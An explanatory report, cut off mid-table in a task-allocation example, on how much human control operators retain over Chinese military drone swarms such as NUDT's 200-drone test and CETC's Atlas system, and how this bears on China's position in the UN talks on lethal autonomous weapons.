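# Human control in Chinese drone swarms and China's position on lethal autonomous weapons

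## Drone swarms, human control and the UN weapons talks

A drone swarm is a group of drones that share information and coordinate their actions, so one person can direct many at once. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, is developing swarms with state companies and military universities. In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV reported on a test and said one soldier could control more than 200 drones, according to OODA Loop's *1 soldier, 200 drones*. China also takes part in United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which are weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. Since 2018 it has called for a ban on the use of fully autonomous ones. Whether China's swarms are compatible with that position depends largely on what a person still does when a swarm attacks.

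### What makes a group of drones a swarm

Drones in a swarm exchange data, such as their positions and what their sensors have picked up, and software uses the data to adjust what the group does. If a scout crashes, another drone can take over its part of the search. Software does at least some of the task allocation, which means deciding which drone does which job. A hundred drones flying towards the same airfield, each with its own pilot, may look like a swarm, but each drone responds only to its pilot. If one crashes, the others carry on as before unless the pilots talk to each other.

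Large numbers and neat formations are therefore little evidence that drones can coordinate themselves. Robert Tollast makes this point in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank. He notes that some visions of Chinese swarms over Taiwan draw on light shows, in which every drone follows a pre-programmed route. Tollast reserves the idea of collective intelligence for drones that react together to new situations without instruction. Most current systems use the more modest "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" operation, his term for software handling enough of the flying that one person can manage many aircraft.

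The two abilities affect human control differently. An operator whose software only flies the drones still assigns their tasks, but drones that can react collectively may change which of them scouts and which attacks after the operator has given the order. A report that one soldier controls 200 drones could describe either arrangement.

Progress has still been quick. A 2007 study predicted that one person could reliably control no more than five vehicles, even with perfect autonomy; Tollast puts today's figure at 100. The main obstacle was limited computing power on the aircraft. In experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2006, a computer on the ground had to feed data to a handful of drones, and each trial took weeks to plan. Small, powerful chips arrived around 2015 and let drones process camera images on board. This also made it more practical for a drone to continue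 after losing contact with its human operator (a "lost link").

According to Tollast, armed forces have shown swarms in live-fire trials, but nobody has used them on a meaningful scale in battle in Ukraine. China seemed to be at a comparable stage in 2025. *PLA Concepts of UAV Swarms and Manned/Unmanned Teaming*, a report from the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, describes the PLA as keen to build its forces around unmanned systems. According to FlightGlobal's summary, the report surveyed Chinese academic papers and concluded that the PLA had not fully realised its swarm concepts and had some way to go before fielding them broadly. The report predates the demonstrations of 2026, so it is better evidence of the state of Chinese research at the time than of the PLA's current capabilities.

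### The kill chain and the three degrees of human control

The kill chain is the sequence of finding a target, deciding to attack it, striking it and checking the result. *What are LAWS?*, an introduction from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), describes the loitering munition, an exploding drone that waits around a predefined area until a target appears. Either an operator on the ground or automated sensors on board may locate the target, which is the first step in the chain.

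Suppose a commander believes an enemy radar truck is somewhere in a wooded valley. Before a drone is launched, a person marks the valley on a map, enters the type of vehicle to look for and sets a time limit. The drone takes off and begins to circle. From then on, each step can go in one of three ways.

| Step | A person decides | A person supervises | No person takes part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find: a large vehicle appears under the trees | The operator spots it on the video | Software marks it while the operator watches | Onboard sensors detect it and no video goes back |
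| Identify: radar truck, timber lorry or decoy? | The operator studies the image and judges | Software labels it and the operator can correct the label | Software labels it and moves to the next step |
| Decide: attack this vehicle now? | The operator approves the attack | Software starts the attack unless the operator cancels | Software starts the attack and nobody can cancel |
| Strike | The operator steers the drone to the truck | The drone steers itself and the operator can call it off | The drone steers itself with no way to recall it |
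| Check: is the radar out of action? | The operator inspects the video from another drone | Software estimates the damage and the operator reviews it | Software estimates the damage and may send another drone |

The usual terms for human control describe a person's role in the decision to attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, it can attack without approval while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets, and no one can approve or stop the attack. A drone that steers itself and finds and identifies a truck still has a human in the loop if it must wait for approval before attacking.

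These labels don't fully describe how much control a person has. An operator who approves an attack may have only the software's classification of the target to rely on. If the software has mistaken a timber lorry for a radar truck, approval protects the driver only if the operator has enough time and information to notice. Supervision also depends on time, and on a working link. If jamming cuts the link while the drone is free to attack, a human on the loop becomes a human out of the loop, though nobody has changed the drone or its orders. A design that makes the drone turn back or shut down when it loses the link avoids this.

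A swarm makes human control harder. Target identification, which means deciding what an object is and whether it is the kind of object to attack, may draw on several drones' sensors at once, and a dozen attacks may need a decision in the same minute. One operator can approve each attack separately or approve the whole group at once. Both are loosely called "approval", but only separate approvals mean that a person has considered each target.

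A weapon can have autonomous functions without using artificial intelligence. UNODA counts mines among such weapons because, once armed, they go off when triggered, though most contain nothing that anyone would call AI. Conversely, an image-recognition program may only highlight objects for a person who makes every decision.

### How the UN talks work

States discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to ban or restrict weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. It has 128 parties, including China, Russia and the United States, according to UNODA's *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*. The Convention itself contains mostly general provisions, and separate protocols set the rules on particular weapons. UNODA's *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* lists five protocols, which cover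 fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosives left behind after a war. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is the most important precedent for autonomous weapons because states agreed to it before anyone had used such a laser in war.

Under Article 4 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may decline the rest. The laser protocol has 111 parties, and the one on explosive remnants has 99. Any party may propose a new protocol, and a conference meets to consider it if a majority of the parties, numbering at least eighteen, agrees. An adopted protocol takes effect six months after twenty states have consented to it, and it binds only states that consent. A government that dislikes a proposed ban on autonomous weapons can therefore object to the text, or let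 others adopt it and stay out.

The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) does the preparatory work. According to UNODA's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW*, the parties set up the group in 2016 after three years of informal meetings. It first met in 2017 and is open to all parties. It produced eleven guiding principles by 2019, but it cannot make law. It reports to the parties, who decide how to act on its findings. Its mandate for 2024 to 2026, which UNODA reproduces, was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Because this wording left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, states that wanted one and states that did not could work on the same draft.

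That draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), characterizes a LAWS as a system that "can identify, select, and engage a target, without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. A system can still fit this description if a person set the parameters of the target beforehand. Marking the valley and entering "radar truck" alone would therefore not take the drone out of the category. Falling into the category would not make the drone illegal. The draft prohibits LAWS that cannot comply with international humanitarian law, the law governing conduct in war, and calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the others. The suggested measures include limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time or have it deactivate itself.

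The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, according to *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) described the agreed definition as a first step towards possible treaty talks. According to a United Nations transcript of the September session, the group distinguished between cases where the people planning an attack have chosen a specific group of targets, such as a formation they have identified, and cases where they give the system a class of targets. For a swarm, six identified trucks would be a specific group, while any radar truck in a valley would be a class. A system that chooses for itself which members of a class to attack remains within the characterization.

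The UN weapons talks operate by consensus, although the word appears in neither the treaty's article on new protocols nor the rules of procedure, as Tim Caughley of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research pointed out in Disarmament Insight (2011). Article 8 requires states to adopt protocols "in the same manner as this Convention", and they had adopted the Convention by consensus. Some states had opposed a strict consensus rule in 1980 but went along because they had few objections to the text itself. Caughley concluded that states were mistaken to treat consensus as mandatory for every decision. In practice they still do, so one objection is enough to stop a text.

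Objections can block formal meetings as well as reports. In 2021 the GGE failed to adopt a substantive report, largely because of opposition from Russia and a handful of other states, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. In 2024 the parties had to hold their annual meeting informally. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that favours civil-society access, reports in *CCW meeting made informal due to Russia's objections to civil society* (2024) that Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only with restrictions on observers.

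The Review Conference of November 2026 shows in the most detail how consensus works in practice. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes a clear majority backing negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, alternatives in square brackets, which mark disputed wording, surrounded the key parts of the proposal. At about two on Saturday morning, the text still provided for states to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and the details of who objected to what are second-hand because the bargaining took place behind closed doors. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*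 (2026), an Associated Press story, confirms that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules.

Consensus also makes it hard to tell where states stand. A state that would rather have no treaty can stay silent while another objects, and a state that joins a consensus may simply have found the text too weak to be worth blocking. Recorded votes in the UN General Assembly, where a majority can pass a resolution, show more about a government's position, though these resolutions do not bind states as a treaty would.

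### The Chinese bodies and the evidence about them

Three Chinese institutions matter most here. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) is a state-owned company that makes military electronics, including radar and communications equipment, and develops drone swarms. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) is a PLA university that trains officers and conducts weapons research; it ran the test with one soldier and more than 200 drones. The Foreign Ministry represents China in the UN talks and publishes its positions. Diplomats, not swarm developers, write China's definition of an unacceptable weapon, so their papers do not necessarily reflect what engineers at CETC or NUDT have designed.

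Much of the public evidence on the swarms originates on state television. In 2023, for example, a documentary series for the PLA's 96th anniversary revealed a drone swarm supposedly capable of "self-repair", according to *PLA unveils 'self-repairing' drone swarm, interactive AR tech* (Liu, 2023) in the state-run Global Times. Such a programme is good evidence that a project exists and that the authorities want it known. Footage may also show drones flying or hitting something, but it seldom shows how many attempts failed, whether anyone jammed the signals, or what the operator had entered beforehand. The EurAsian Times (2026) reported that in a March 2026 demonstration of the Atlas swarm system, the drones "independently located" a command vehicle among three similar targets. This claim concerns identification and leaves open whether a person then approved the strike.

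Foreign coverage adds less confirmation than its volume suggests, because many articles may repeat a single broadcast. The China Aerospace Studies Institute observes that even slight hints of operational use attract considerable Western media attention. Manufacturers' articles can be more specific about what a system is meant to do, including the operator's role, but companies are promoting a product and have little reason to publish its failures. Research papers describe methods and assumptions that other specialists can examine, but many report simulations, and a working algorithm does not establish that the PLA has put it into a weapon.

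Official UN documents are the strongest evidence of states' diplomatic positions. A working paper gives the exact wording of a proposal, and a voting record shows how each delegation voted. Neither shows how a particular Chinese swarm works, and no inspector checks whether a state's weapons match its statements in Geneva.

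## What one operator does with a hundred or more drones

### The January 2026 test

CCTV reported on the NUDT test on 20 January 2026, according to Morris, Gao and Cheng (2026) in *PLA Watch 14*, a newsletter from the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. The swarm consisted of fixed-wing drones, which fly like small aeroplanes and cannot hover. *One operator, 200 drones* (2026), from the Indian news site Rediff, relays the South China Morning Post's account of the broadcast. In that account, the central claim is that "even a single person can control a swarm of more than 200" of these drones, launched simultaneously from several vehicles. According to Tom's Hardware, each launch vehicle, the Swarm I, can carry 48 drones, so a swarm of more than 200 would need at least five.

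Xiang Xiaojia, a research fellow at NUDT, told CCTV that every drone carries an "intelligent algorithm" and that the drones form a swarm through "interconnection and autonomous negotiation". According to Rediff, some drones scout, some jam or act as decoys, and others attack, and each can reportedly switch roles. Morris and colleagues give the clearest statement in the coverage of how person and software share the work, describing algorithms, not the soldier, as allocating the tasks.

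Rediff describes footage of researchers watching the live status of multiple drones on a screen. Its description doesn't mention anyone picking a target, approving an attack or calling a drone back. NDTV's headline, *Chinese army showcases 200 drone swarm controlled by single operator*, suggests that the army displayed all 200 drones, but CCTV described how many one person *can* control. The figure may therefore be the system's stated capacity, not the number of drones that flew that day.

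China had already flown 200 fixed-wing drones together by 2017, according to Ma's report in the Chinese edition of the Global Times, *中国固定翼无人机集群再创记录 200架协同飞行*. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (Ditter, 2025), a study for the US research organisation CNA, describes two later tests by CETC. A 2020 Chinese report covered a vehicle that could launch 48 drones at a time, and in May 2021 CCTV showed a launcher for up to 200. Wang Mingliang, a PLA Air Force senior colonel, called the 2021 test a very important step towards a "true swarm". The January 2026 broadcast added a single person in charge and drones that divide up the roles themselves.

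The April 2025 study by the China Aerospace Studies Institute covers both swarms and teams of crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In these teams, the person in charge may be a pilot flying near the drones. Some evidence suggests that the teams have reached combat units. According to the institute's *9th Aviation Brigade Likely Validates Manned-Unmanned Teaming Combat Methods*, such units began helping to validate teaming methods as early as 2024. The evidence that the 9th Aviation Brigade took part is a claim by one of its maintainers, who said it had supported work on the J-20 stealth fighter and drones penetrating defences together. By contrast, the accounts of the January swarm test name only the university.

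### Where NUDT's engineers placed the operator in 2019

*Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* (Liu, Wang et al., 2019), an NUDT paper, is much more specific about the operator than the broadcast. It describes a prototype that the team built and flew. The last of the paper's nine authors, Xiaojia Xiang, has the same name and university as the researcher on CCTV. The prototype was far smaller than the 2026 swarm and may differ from it in many ways, but the paper shows how engineers at the same university approached the problem.

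The system has five layers. The lowest keeps each aircraft stable and on course. The second recognises objects in the camera image and plans the aircraft's route. A coordination layer splits a mission into tasks and distributes them, and a communication layer carries the messages. These four layers run largely on the drones, each of which makes its own decisions without a central controller. The operator is involved only in the fifth, the human interaction layer, which is on the ground.

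Drones negotiate in the coordination layer by exchanging information until they have divided the tasks without conflicts, for example by agreeing which drone should track which target. If Xiang used the term in the same sense in 2026, "autonomous negotiation" means that software allocates the tasks after the operator has given the swarm a mission.

The operator has two kinds of screen, one for monitoring and one for commands. Liu and colleagues rejected ordinary ground stations, where a person supervises each aircraft's flight, because the workload "will overwhelm the operators". They proposed commands such as "search targets", "track targets" and "develop formation" instead. An operator can string several together, and the ground station sends each one after the drones have acknowledged the one before. They add that this depends heavily on how autonomous the swarm can be.

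Their remark about workload is a design judgement based on field experience. They did not measure how operators' reaction times or errors changed as the number of drones grew. The remark is also about flying the aircraft, and gives little indication of how many possible targets a person can assess.

The proposed monitoring screen bears on that second problem. Liu and colleagues write that software should analyse the sensor data before displaying it and highlight the results of interest. This spares the operator from watching dozens of video feeds, but the operator then starts from the software's selection. If the program misses an ambulance beside a radar truck, there may be nothing on the screen to draw attention to it.

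Wu Minwen, a senior colonel and professor at NUDT, has presented the same transfer of work as a military advantage. Ditter quotes Wu on "algorithmization", which means letting algorithms and microprocessors process large amounts of information. Wu thinks this gives a swarm abilities that a human operator lacks.

The flight experiments covered an area of five square kilometres. The largest used 21 fixed-wing drones in three groups of seven, all airborne within 110 seconds. The average position error stayed at around ten metres as the number of drones rose from 3 to 21, which is good evidence that the formation software could handle more aircraft. Only three drones were used to test target recognition and tracking. They circled a target at a radius of 100 metres, evenly spaced so that two could keep it in view when a building blocked the third. The experiments did not include a strike, and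 they did not test a person's ability to judge many targets at once, let alone approve attacks on them.

### Which jobs the operator has

The operator of a swarm can do anything from choosing the area before launch to calling off an attack in its last seconds. The table compares three Chinese accounts of who does what. The third is an assessment that CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute published in September 2026. Liang (2026) summarised it for the Global Times in *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors*. "Not stated" means that the available account does not say who does the job.

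| Job | NUDT test, January 2026 | NUDT prototype, 2019 | CETC assessment, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the mission and area | Not stated | Person | Not stated |
| Choose the payloads | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Decide the launch order | Not stated | Not stated; drones take off one by one after a launch command | Not stated |
| Divide the tasks | Software | Software | Software |
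| Approve targets | Not stated | No attack took place | Not stated; software screens targets |
| Watch | People at a screen | Person | Not stated |
| Abort | Not stated | A person can take over an individual drone | Not stated |

Choosing payloads is a form of control, because a drone with a camera and no warhead cannot blow up a truck, whatever its software does. If a crew arms only 20 drones out of 200, the swarm can make at most 20 explosive attacks. Role switching weakens this limit if every drone carries the equipment to both scout and strike, as CCTV's description might suggest, because the software could then use any of the 200 to attack. Liang reports that swarms can carry various payloads to suit different targets, but does not say who chooses them.

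The empty cells on approval matter most for human control. CETC's institute credits Chinese swarms with "autonomous target screening" and with supporting every step from reconnaissance to precision strike and damage assessment. Together these cover most or all of the kill chain, and Liang's summary does not mention an operator at any stage. The institute also lists five capabilities by which to judge a swarm: survivability, situational awareness, planning and decision-making, mission execution, and learning. The list does not include an operator's ability to understand or stop the swarm.

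A second state-owned manufacturer makes Hongshan, software for managing drones and other unmanned vehicles, which Liang (2026) describes in *Upgraded China-made autonomous mission management system to debut at Airshow China 2026*. The manufacturer plans to send commands from a control centre in Zhuhai to a base about 2,600 kilometres away. The system produces "AI-generated strike plans", and the vehicles at the base form groups by themselves. A person evidently gives the commands, but it is not clear from Liang's report whether a command starts a mission, accepts a whole strike plan or approves one target.

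These omissions are only weak evidence that no approval step exists. Companies advertise new features, and an "approve" button is not new. The PLA could also have rules for strikes that it does not discuss on television. But the omissions don't support the assumption that a person "in control" must be approving each target either. The rules of at least one Chinese exercise, a CETC swarm contest reported by Ma, barred human intervention from take-off to landing, including while the drones distinguished real targets from false ones and hit them.

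Aborting is slightly better documented, at least for the prototype. Liu and colleagues included a separate radio channel for taking over each aircraft by hand, to protect it in an accident. A pilot can rescue one drone this way, but a lone operator who wants to stop 200 would need a single command to the whole swarm. The accounts of the January test mention no such command, and none describes an operator cancelling an attack that had begun.

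### How long individual approval takes

Suppose, for example, that an operator needs ten seconds to review one attack, which means looking at the image, comparing it with what else is known about the place, and approving or rejecting the strike. One person would need 16 minutes to review 96 attacks and a little over 33 minutes to review 200. Splitting the attacks evenly between two people would halve those times. The table shows how the result changes with faster and slower reviews.

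| Separate attacks | 3 seconds per review | 10 seconds per review | 30 seconds per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 seconds | 1 minute | 3 minutes |
| 96 | 4 minutes 48 seconds | 16 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 200 | 10 minutes | 33 minutes 20 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes |

The figure of 96 is CETC's claim for how many drones one person can control, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). The calculation assumes the most demanding case, in which every drone attacks a different target. In a real swarm, some drones would scout or jam. If a quarter of a 200-drone swarm attacked separate targets, the operator's 50 reviews would take 8 minutes and 20 seconds.

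Even so, waiting causes problems. Fixed-wing drones must keep flying while they wait, and the ones in NUDT's 2019 prototype had a nominal endurance of one hour. The last drone in a queue of 200 would spend about 33 minutes of that hour circling, and in that time a truck travelling at 40 kilometres per hour could move about 22 kilometres. A swarm that attacks gradually also loses much of its surprise. If a commander wanted 96 attacks on separate targets within one minute, and the operator had to approve them during that minute, the operator would have little more than half a second for each, which is enough time to press the button but not to judge what is in the picture.

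Individual review becomes impractical with larger swarms. Ditter reports that Wu envisages thousands or even tens of thousands of drones. At ten seconds each, 10,000 reviews would take one person almost 28 hours.

Individual approval can still be possible with a large swarm. Bridges and hangars do not move, so an operator can examine all 96 targets the day before and the drones can still strike together, although different people may be there during the attack. The commander can also assign more reviewers. Four people would finish the 200 reviews in 8 minutes and 20 seconds, but the swarm would no longer have a single operator. Individual approval is hardest for mobile targets that the swarm finds during the mission, which are also the targets for which armies most want a fast swarm.

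Approving one target for a whole group of drones can remove the problem without weakening the operator's judgement. If all 96 drones are to attack a single warship, one ten-second review covers every drone. If they are to attack six radar trucks, with sixteen drones assigned to each, the six reviews take a minute. The operator has to judge the targets, so the number of drones hardly matters as long as there are few targets and the software sends the drones only to those targets.

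The operator's decision covers the attack only if the drones keep to the approved targets. According to Liang, CETC's institute lists "dynamic task allocation" among the techniques that China has fully mastered. Suppose the first four drones destroy one of the six trucks and twelve are left over. Software might send them to another truck on the approved list, and the operator's decision would still cover the attack. If it sends them to a newly detected seventh truck, no person has considered that target, even though somebody approved the group the drones belong to.

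Approving a category has the same weakness from the start. An operator who authorises attacks on "radar trucks in the valley" presses a button once, however many trucks there are, and the software decides which vehicles qualify. If it mistakes timber lorries for radar trucks, it may repeat the error with every lorry it meets. The phrase "one operator controls the swarm" covers both kinds of approval, whereas the GGE distinguishes a specific group of targets from a class of targets.

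### Control as supervision

DroneXL, a drone news site, urged caution about the single-operator claim soon after the January broadcast. In its reading, the soldier sets objectives and monitors the drones' status, while algorithms handle flight paths, collision avoidance and task distribution. If the automation failed during a mission, nobody could steer 200 aircraft by hand. DroneXL also thought the test almost certainly took place in clear skies over terrain mapped in advance. That part is inference, since the site relied on NDTV's report, but its account of the operator's role agrees well with NUDT's 2019 design. NUDT's engineers wanted to automate the flying because they expected it to be too much for one person. Tollast's term "Single Operator, Multi-Platform" would fairly describe at least this part of what CCTV reported.

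The sceptical reading makes the figure of 200 more believable, because supervising a mission is much easier than piloting every aircraft in it. But it also makes the figure less informative about the use of force, because a supervisor might approve every target, only be able to cancel attacks, or only monitor the drones' battery levels and positions. The footage of people looking at a screen is consistent with all three.

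The number of people involved is also uncertain, because CCTV's ratio may count only the person in control. By 2019 NUDT's team had also built a tablet control station, intended for drone pilots and for senior figures who wanted to follow the flight. CETC's Atlas system has a command vehicle and a support vehicle as well as a launch vehicle. If people in those vehicles also examine images, rather than only maintaining and launching the drones, the system involves more human judgement than "one operator" suggests.

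A simple trial in which the swarm finds a target and the operator does nothing could settle much of this. If the drones hold their attack, a human is in the loop for that decision. If they attack, the human is at best on the loop, and a second trial would show whether the operator can cancel the attack. Unedited footage of the operator's screen from detection to impact would be enough to document the result, if it also showed what people had entered before launch. An operating manual or the system's log could also provide the evidence. Hongshan's maker advertises "traceability", so some Chinese systems may keep such records.

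To support the claim about numbers, NUDT would have to publish how many drones flew, how many attacked separate targets and how many people sat at consoles. It is harder to establish whether the approvals involved real judgement, but testers could place decoys among the targets, send the operator requests at a faster rate, and count how many decoys the operator still rejects.

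## How a swarm identifies targets and divides the work

On 25 March 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV gave an unusually detailed account of a swarm attack by CETC's Atlas system. It called the attack the system's first full-process demonstration, from reconnaissance to a hit. An engineer described both target identification and the strike as autonomous, but an attack involves several decisions, and software can make some of them while people make the others.

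### The Atlas demonstration

CCTV's *China's drone swarm system shows precision strike capabilities* (2026) is a video package with a script for broadcasters outside mainland China. According to the script, Atlas carried out "coordinated reconnaissance" of three similar-looking targets on a test range and identified one as the command vehicle. The launcher then released a swarm of drones, which locked onto the target in flight and struck it. Locking on normally means that a drone's sensors pick out one object and keep following it.

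Zhang Wei, an engineer at CETC's Intelligent Technology Research Institute, said in a commentary that the swarm had "autonomously identified the command vehicle" and added, "Next, we will carry out an autonomous strike." Over pictures from a drone's camera, he said that one drone had locked on and was getting closer, and wondered aloud whether it would hit. The drone hit its target.

If Atlas identified the command vehicle before the launcher opened, something other than the drones in that launch must have done the reconnaissance. 央视军事's *首次全流程展示!国产无人机蜂群作战系统震撼亮相* (2026), a text that CCTV's military channel published the same day, also puts the identification before the launch, but in the video the launch comes before Zhang's announcement. Other drones may already have been in the air, or the script may have simplified the sequence.

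The difference matters for human control. If the attacking drones took off only after the identification, there was a pause in which a person could have ordered or refused the launch. A swarm already circling overhead could attack without such a pause. A drone launched separately also has to find the identified vehicle when it arrives. Coordinates may be enough for stationary targets, and neither account mentions any of the three moving. If three lookalikes were moving, the attacking drone could lock onto the wrong one even after a correct identification.

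CCTV reports that one Swarm-2 vehicle carries 48 fixed-wing drones and releases one every three seconds, so the last leaves 2 minutes and 21 seconds after the first. The 96 drones that one operator can reportedly control would fill two vehicles. CCTV does not say how many drones flew in the strike test, and Zhang's commentary describes only one drone's flight to the target.

### What the test shows about identification

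The swarm's main task was to strike the command vehicle among the three targets, according to 央视军事's *大规模、全自主!我国无人机蜂群战力硬核盘点* (2026), the military channel's longer text of 26 March. Army Recognition's *China’s New Atlas Drone Swarm System Demonstrates How Algorithm-Driven Warfare Becomes Operational*, a report from a defence trade site, likewise refers to the "intended command vehicle". Somebody had apparently chosen the type of target before the test began, and the software had to identify which of the three objects matched it.

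Picking out the command vehicle from three similar vehicles is a real ability, but one success is weak evidence of reliability. A system that guessed would choose correctly a third of the time. Five correct choices in a row would be much more convincing, since guessing would produce such a run only once in 243 tries. CCTV does not report how many times CETC ran the test or how often the swarm chose wrongly. It also does not explain what distinguished the command vehicle from the other two, so the task may have been harder or easier than "visually similar" suggests.

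Identification was also easier on the range because there were so few objects. For example, software might recognise 95 per cent of command vehicles and mistake 5 per cent of other vehicles for them. Given one command vehicle and two lookalikes, it would label all three correctly about 86 per cent of the time if its errors were independent. In a valley with 100 vehicles, two of them command vehicles, the same software would on average label about seven as command vehicles, and about five of those labels would be wrong because there are far more ordinary vehicles to misidentify.

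CCTV mentions no civilians or civilian vehicles on the range, so the test could not show whether Atlas would have noticed a reason not to attack, such as a bus stopping next to the target or a crew trying to surrender. A system could correctly identify a command vehicle and still miss either of these.

### Whether anyone approved the strike

CCTV's shot list for the broadcast includes an operator of the Atlas system "working" and, later, a screen with the "designated target". The operator might have been approving the attack, watching the drones' positions or checking the launcher. "Designated" could mean that a person had selected the vehicle or that software had drawn a box around it. Neither the script nor the shot list indicates whether a person approved the attack.

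Zhang's words also leave unclear whether a person approved the attack. "We will carry out" an attack shows that the people present knew it was coming, but they would also have known if it followed a timetable and needed nobody's approval. "Autonomous" may mean only that the drone steered itself after a person approved the attack, or that nobody approved it at all.

Several English-language reports fill this gap with details that CCTV did not provide. In *China's Atlas System*, an article for the military site We Are The Mighty, Gramegna (2026) asserts that "no human picked the target." CCTV's accounts do not support that, and the military channel's statement of the swarm's task suggests that a human chose at least the type of target. Gramegna also writes that reconnaissance drones launched first in the test, but CCTV mentions that order only as an option.

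Gramegna's launch figures need the same caution. He describes 48 drones leaving one truck during the demonstration, but CCTV gives 48 as the truck's capacity. He also imagines a truck launching all 48 in under 60 seconds, but at one launch every three seconds, no more than 21 could leave in a minute.

*China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft*, an article on the technology site SlashGear, makes the looser claim that Atlas "allegedly controlled everything on its own", including the opening of the launcher. CCTV's script does make Atlas the subject of those actions. But Atlas is a system with a command vehicle and an operator, and "Atlas opened the launcher" would be a natural way to describe an operator pressing a button. Both SlashGear and Gramegna acknowledge that almost everything the public knows about Atlas comes from Chinese state media.

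A translation can also make a goal look like an existing ability. The Foreign Policy Research Institute quotes CETC's engineers as claiming that the drones "operate entirely on their own without human controls". In the Chinese text from 央视军事, this comes at the end of Zhang's list of where the technology is heading. He describes large numbers of different drones, perhaps together with vehicles on land and water, that would need no human operation and would "have the final say" themselves. He introduces the list with a "goal", and the passage reads most naturally as a plan for future swarms. It still shows that an engineer on the project presented the removal of human operation as something to aim for.

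Chinese state media sometimes show a person making the decision to strike. 人民网's *一场无人机唱“主角”的演练* (2026), a report from the website of the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily, describes an Air Force Aviation University exercise in which small drones helped defend a radar site. One drone automatically marked the position, speed and equipment of three groups of intruders. When a drone later reported an "enemy" command vehicle, the commander tapped a screen to send the strike order to a fire unit. Simulated fire then covered the area, and the drone assessed the damage.

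An instructor said the whole sequence took some tens of seconds, so a human decision does not necessarily slow an attack on a single target very much. However, the commander's tap on a screen does not prove that they had checked the drone's report. Other coverage mentions the human role only in passing. For example, EMSNow, an electronics trade site, notes that Chinese ground robots reportedly need human confirmation to strike. So although CCTV did not mention approval in the Atlas test, someone may still have given it.

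### Four decisions in one attack

Before a swarm strikes, a person or the system must decide which type of object may be attacked, which object is of that type, which drone to send, and whether and when to strike. Who or what decides can differ at each step. The table shows what the Chinese accounts report about these decisions in the Atlas test and the air force exercise.

| Decision | Atlas test, March 2026 | Air force exercise, September 2026 |
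|---|---|---|
| Which type of object may be attacked? | Apparently people, before the test | Not stated |
| Which object is of that type? | Software | Software for the intruders; not stated for the command vehicle |
| Which drone or unit goes? | Not stated | Not stated; the order went to a fire unit |
| When to strike, if at all? | Not stated; Zhang called the strike "autonomous" | The commander |

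Each decision can go wrong in its own way. If a commander defines the target type too broadly, for example as "vehicles with large antennas", the software may correctly match a television crew's van to that description. If the type is suitable but the software misidentifies a timber lorry as a military vehicle, the drone attacks the lorry. A poor choice of drone may waste fuel or leave another task undone. A badly timed strike may hit the right vehicle while children are walking past.

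A person who controls one of these decisions does not necessarily control the others. In the Atlas test, people seem to have chosen "command vehicle" as the type of target, and CCTV clearly credits software with finding the vehicle that matched. The only evidence about the moment of attack is the adjective Zhang used. It could therefore be partly true that a human chose the target and partly true that the swarm did.

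Some software also ranks targets. *人工智能赋能无人侦察机发展* (张 and 陈, 2026), an article in the PLA's newspaper, lists planning routes, classifying targets and judging threat levels among the tasks that reconnaissance drones can do without live remote control. It describes a worldwide trend and does not mention Atlas. Ranking would influence human decisions even though the software doesn't make them. An officer with two minutes to review a list of 40 vehicles will probably look at the top, and so is more likely to notice an ambulance wrongly ranked first than one ranked thirtieth, which may get no attention until a drone is already on its way.

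Engineers treat identification and the division of work as separate problems. *巡飞集群作战系统关键技术综述* (邹, 常 and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese review of research on swarms of loitering munitions, discusses sensing under one heading and cooperative task planning and decision-making under another. It also lists conditions that make both harder in combat, including complex surroundings, limited onboard computing power and poor connections between drones. Progress on one problem need not bring progress on the other, so software that is excellent at sending the nearest drone to a vehicle may still be poor at recognising what the vehicle is.

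### How software divides the work

As a simple example of task allocation, suppose three unarmed drones have to inspect three parked vehicles, one each. The table gives invented flight times in minutes.

| | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone A | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Drone B | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| Drone C | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The shortest flight in the table is drone A's to vehicle 1, which takes two minutes. If A takes that flight, drones B and C must cover the other two vehicles, which takes them 14 minutes combined whichever way they divide them. The total is then 16 minutes. Listing all six possible arrangements shows whether any has a lower total.

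| Vehicle for drone A | Vehicle for drone B | Vehicle for drone C | Total flight time | Last arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 16 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 16 minutes | 8 minutes |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | **13 minutes** | 7 minutes |
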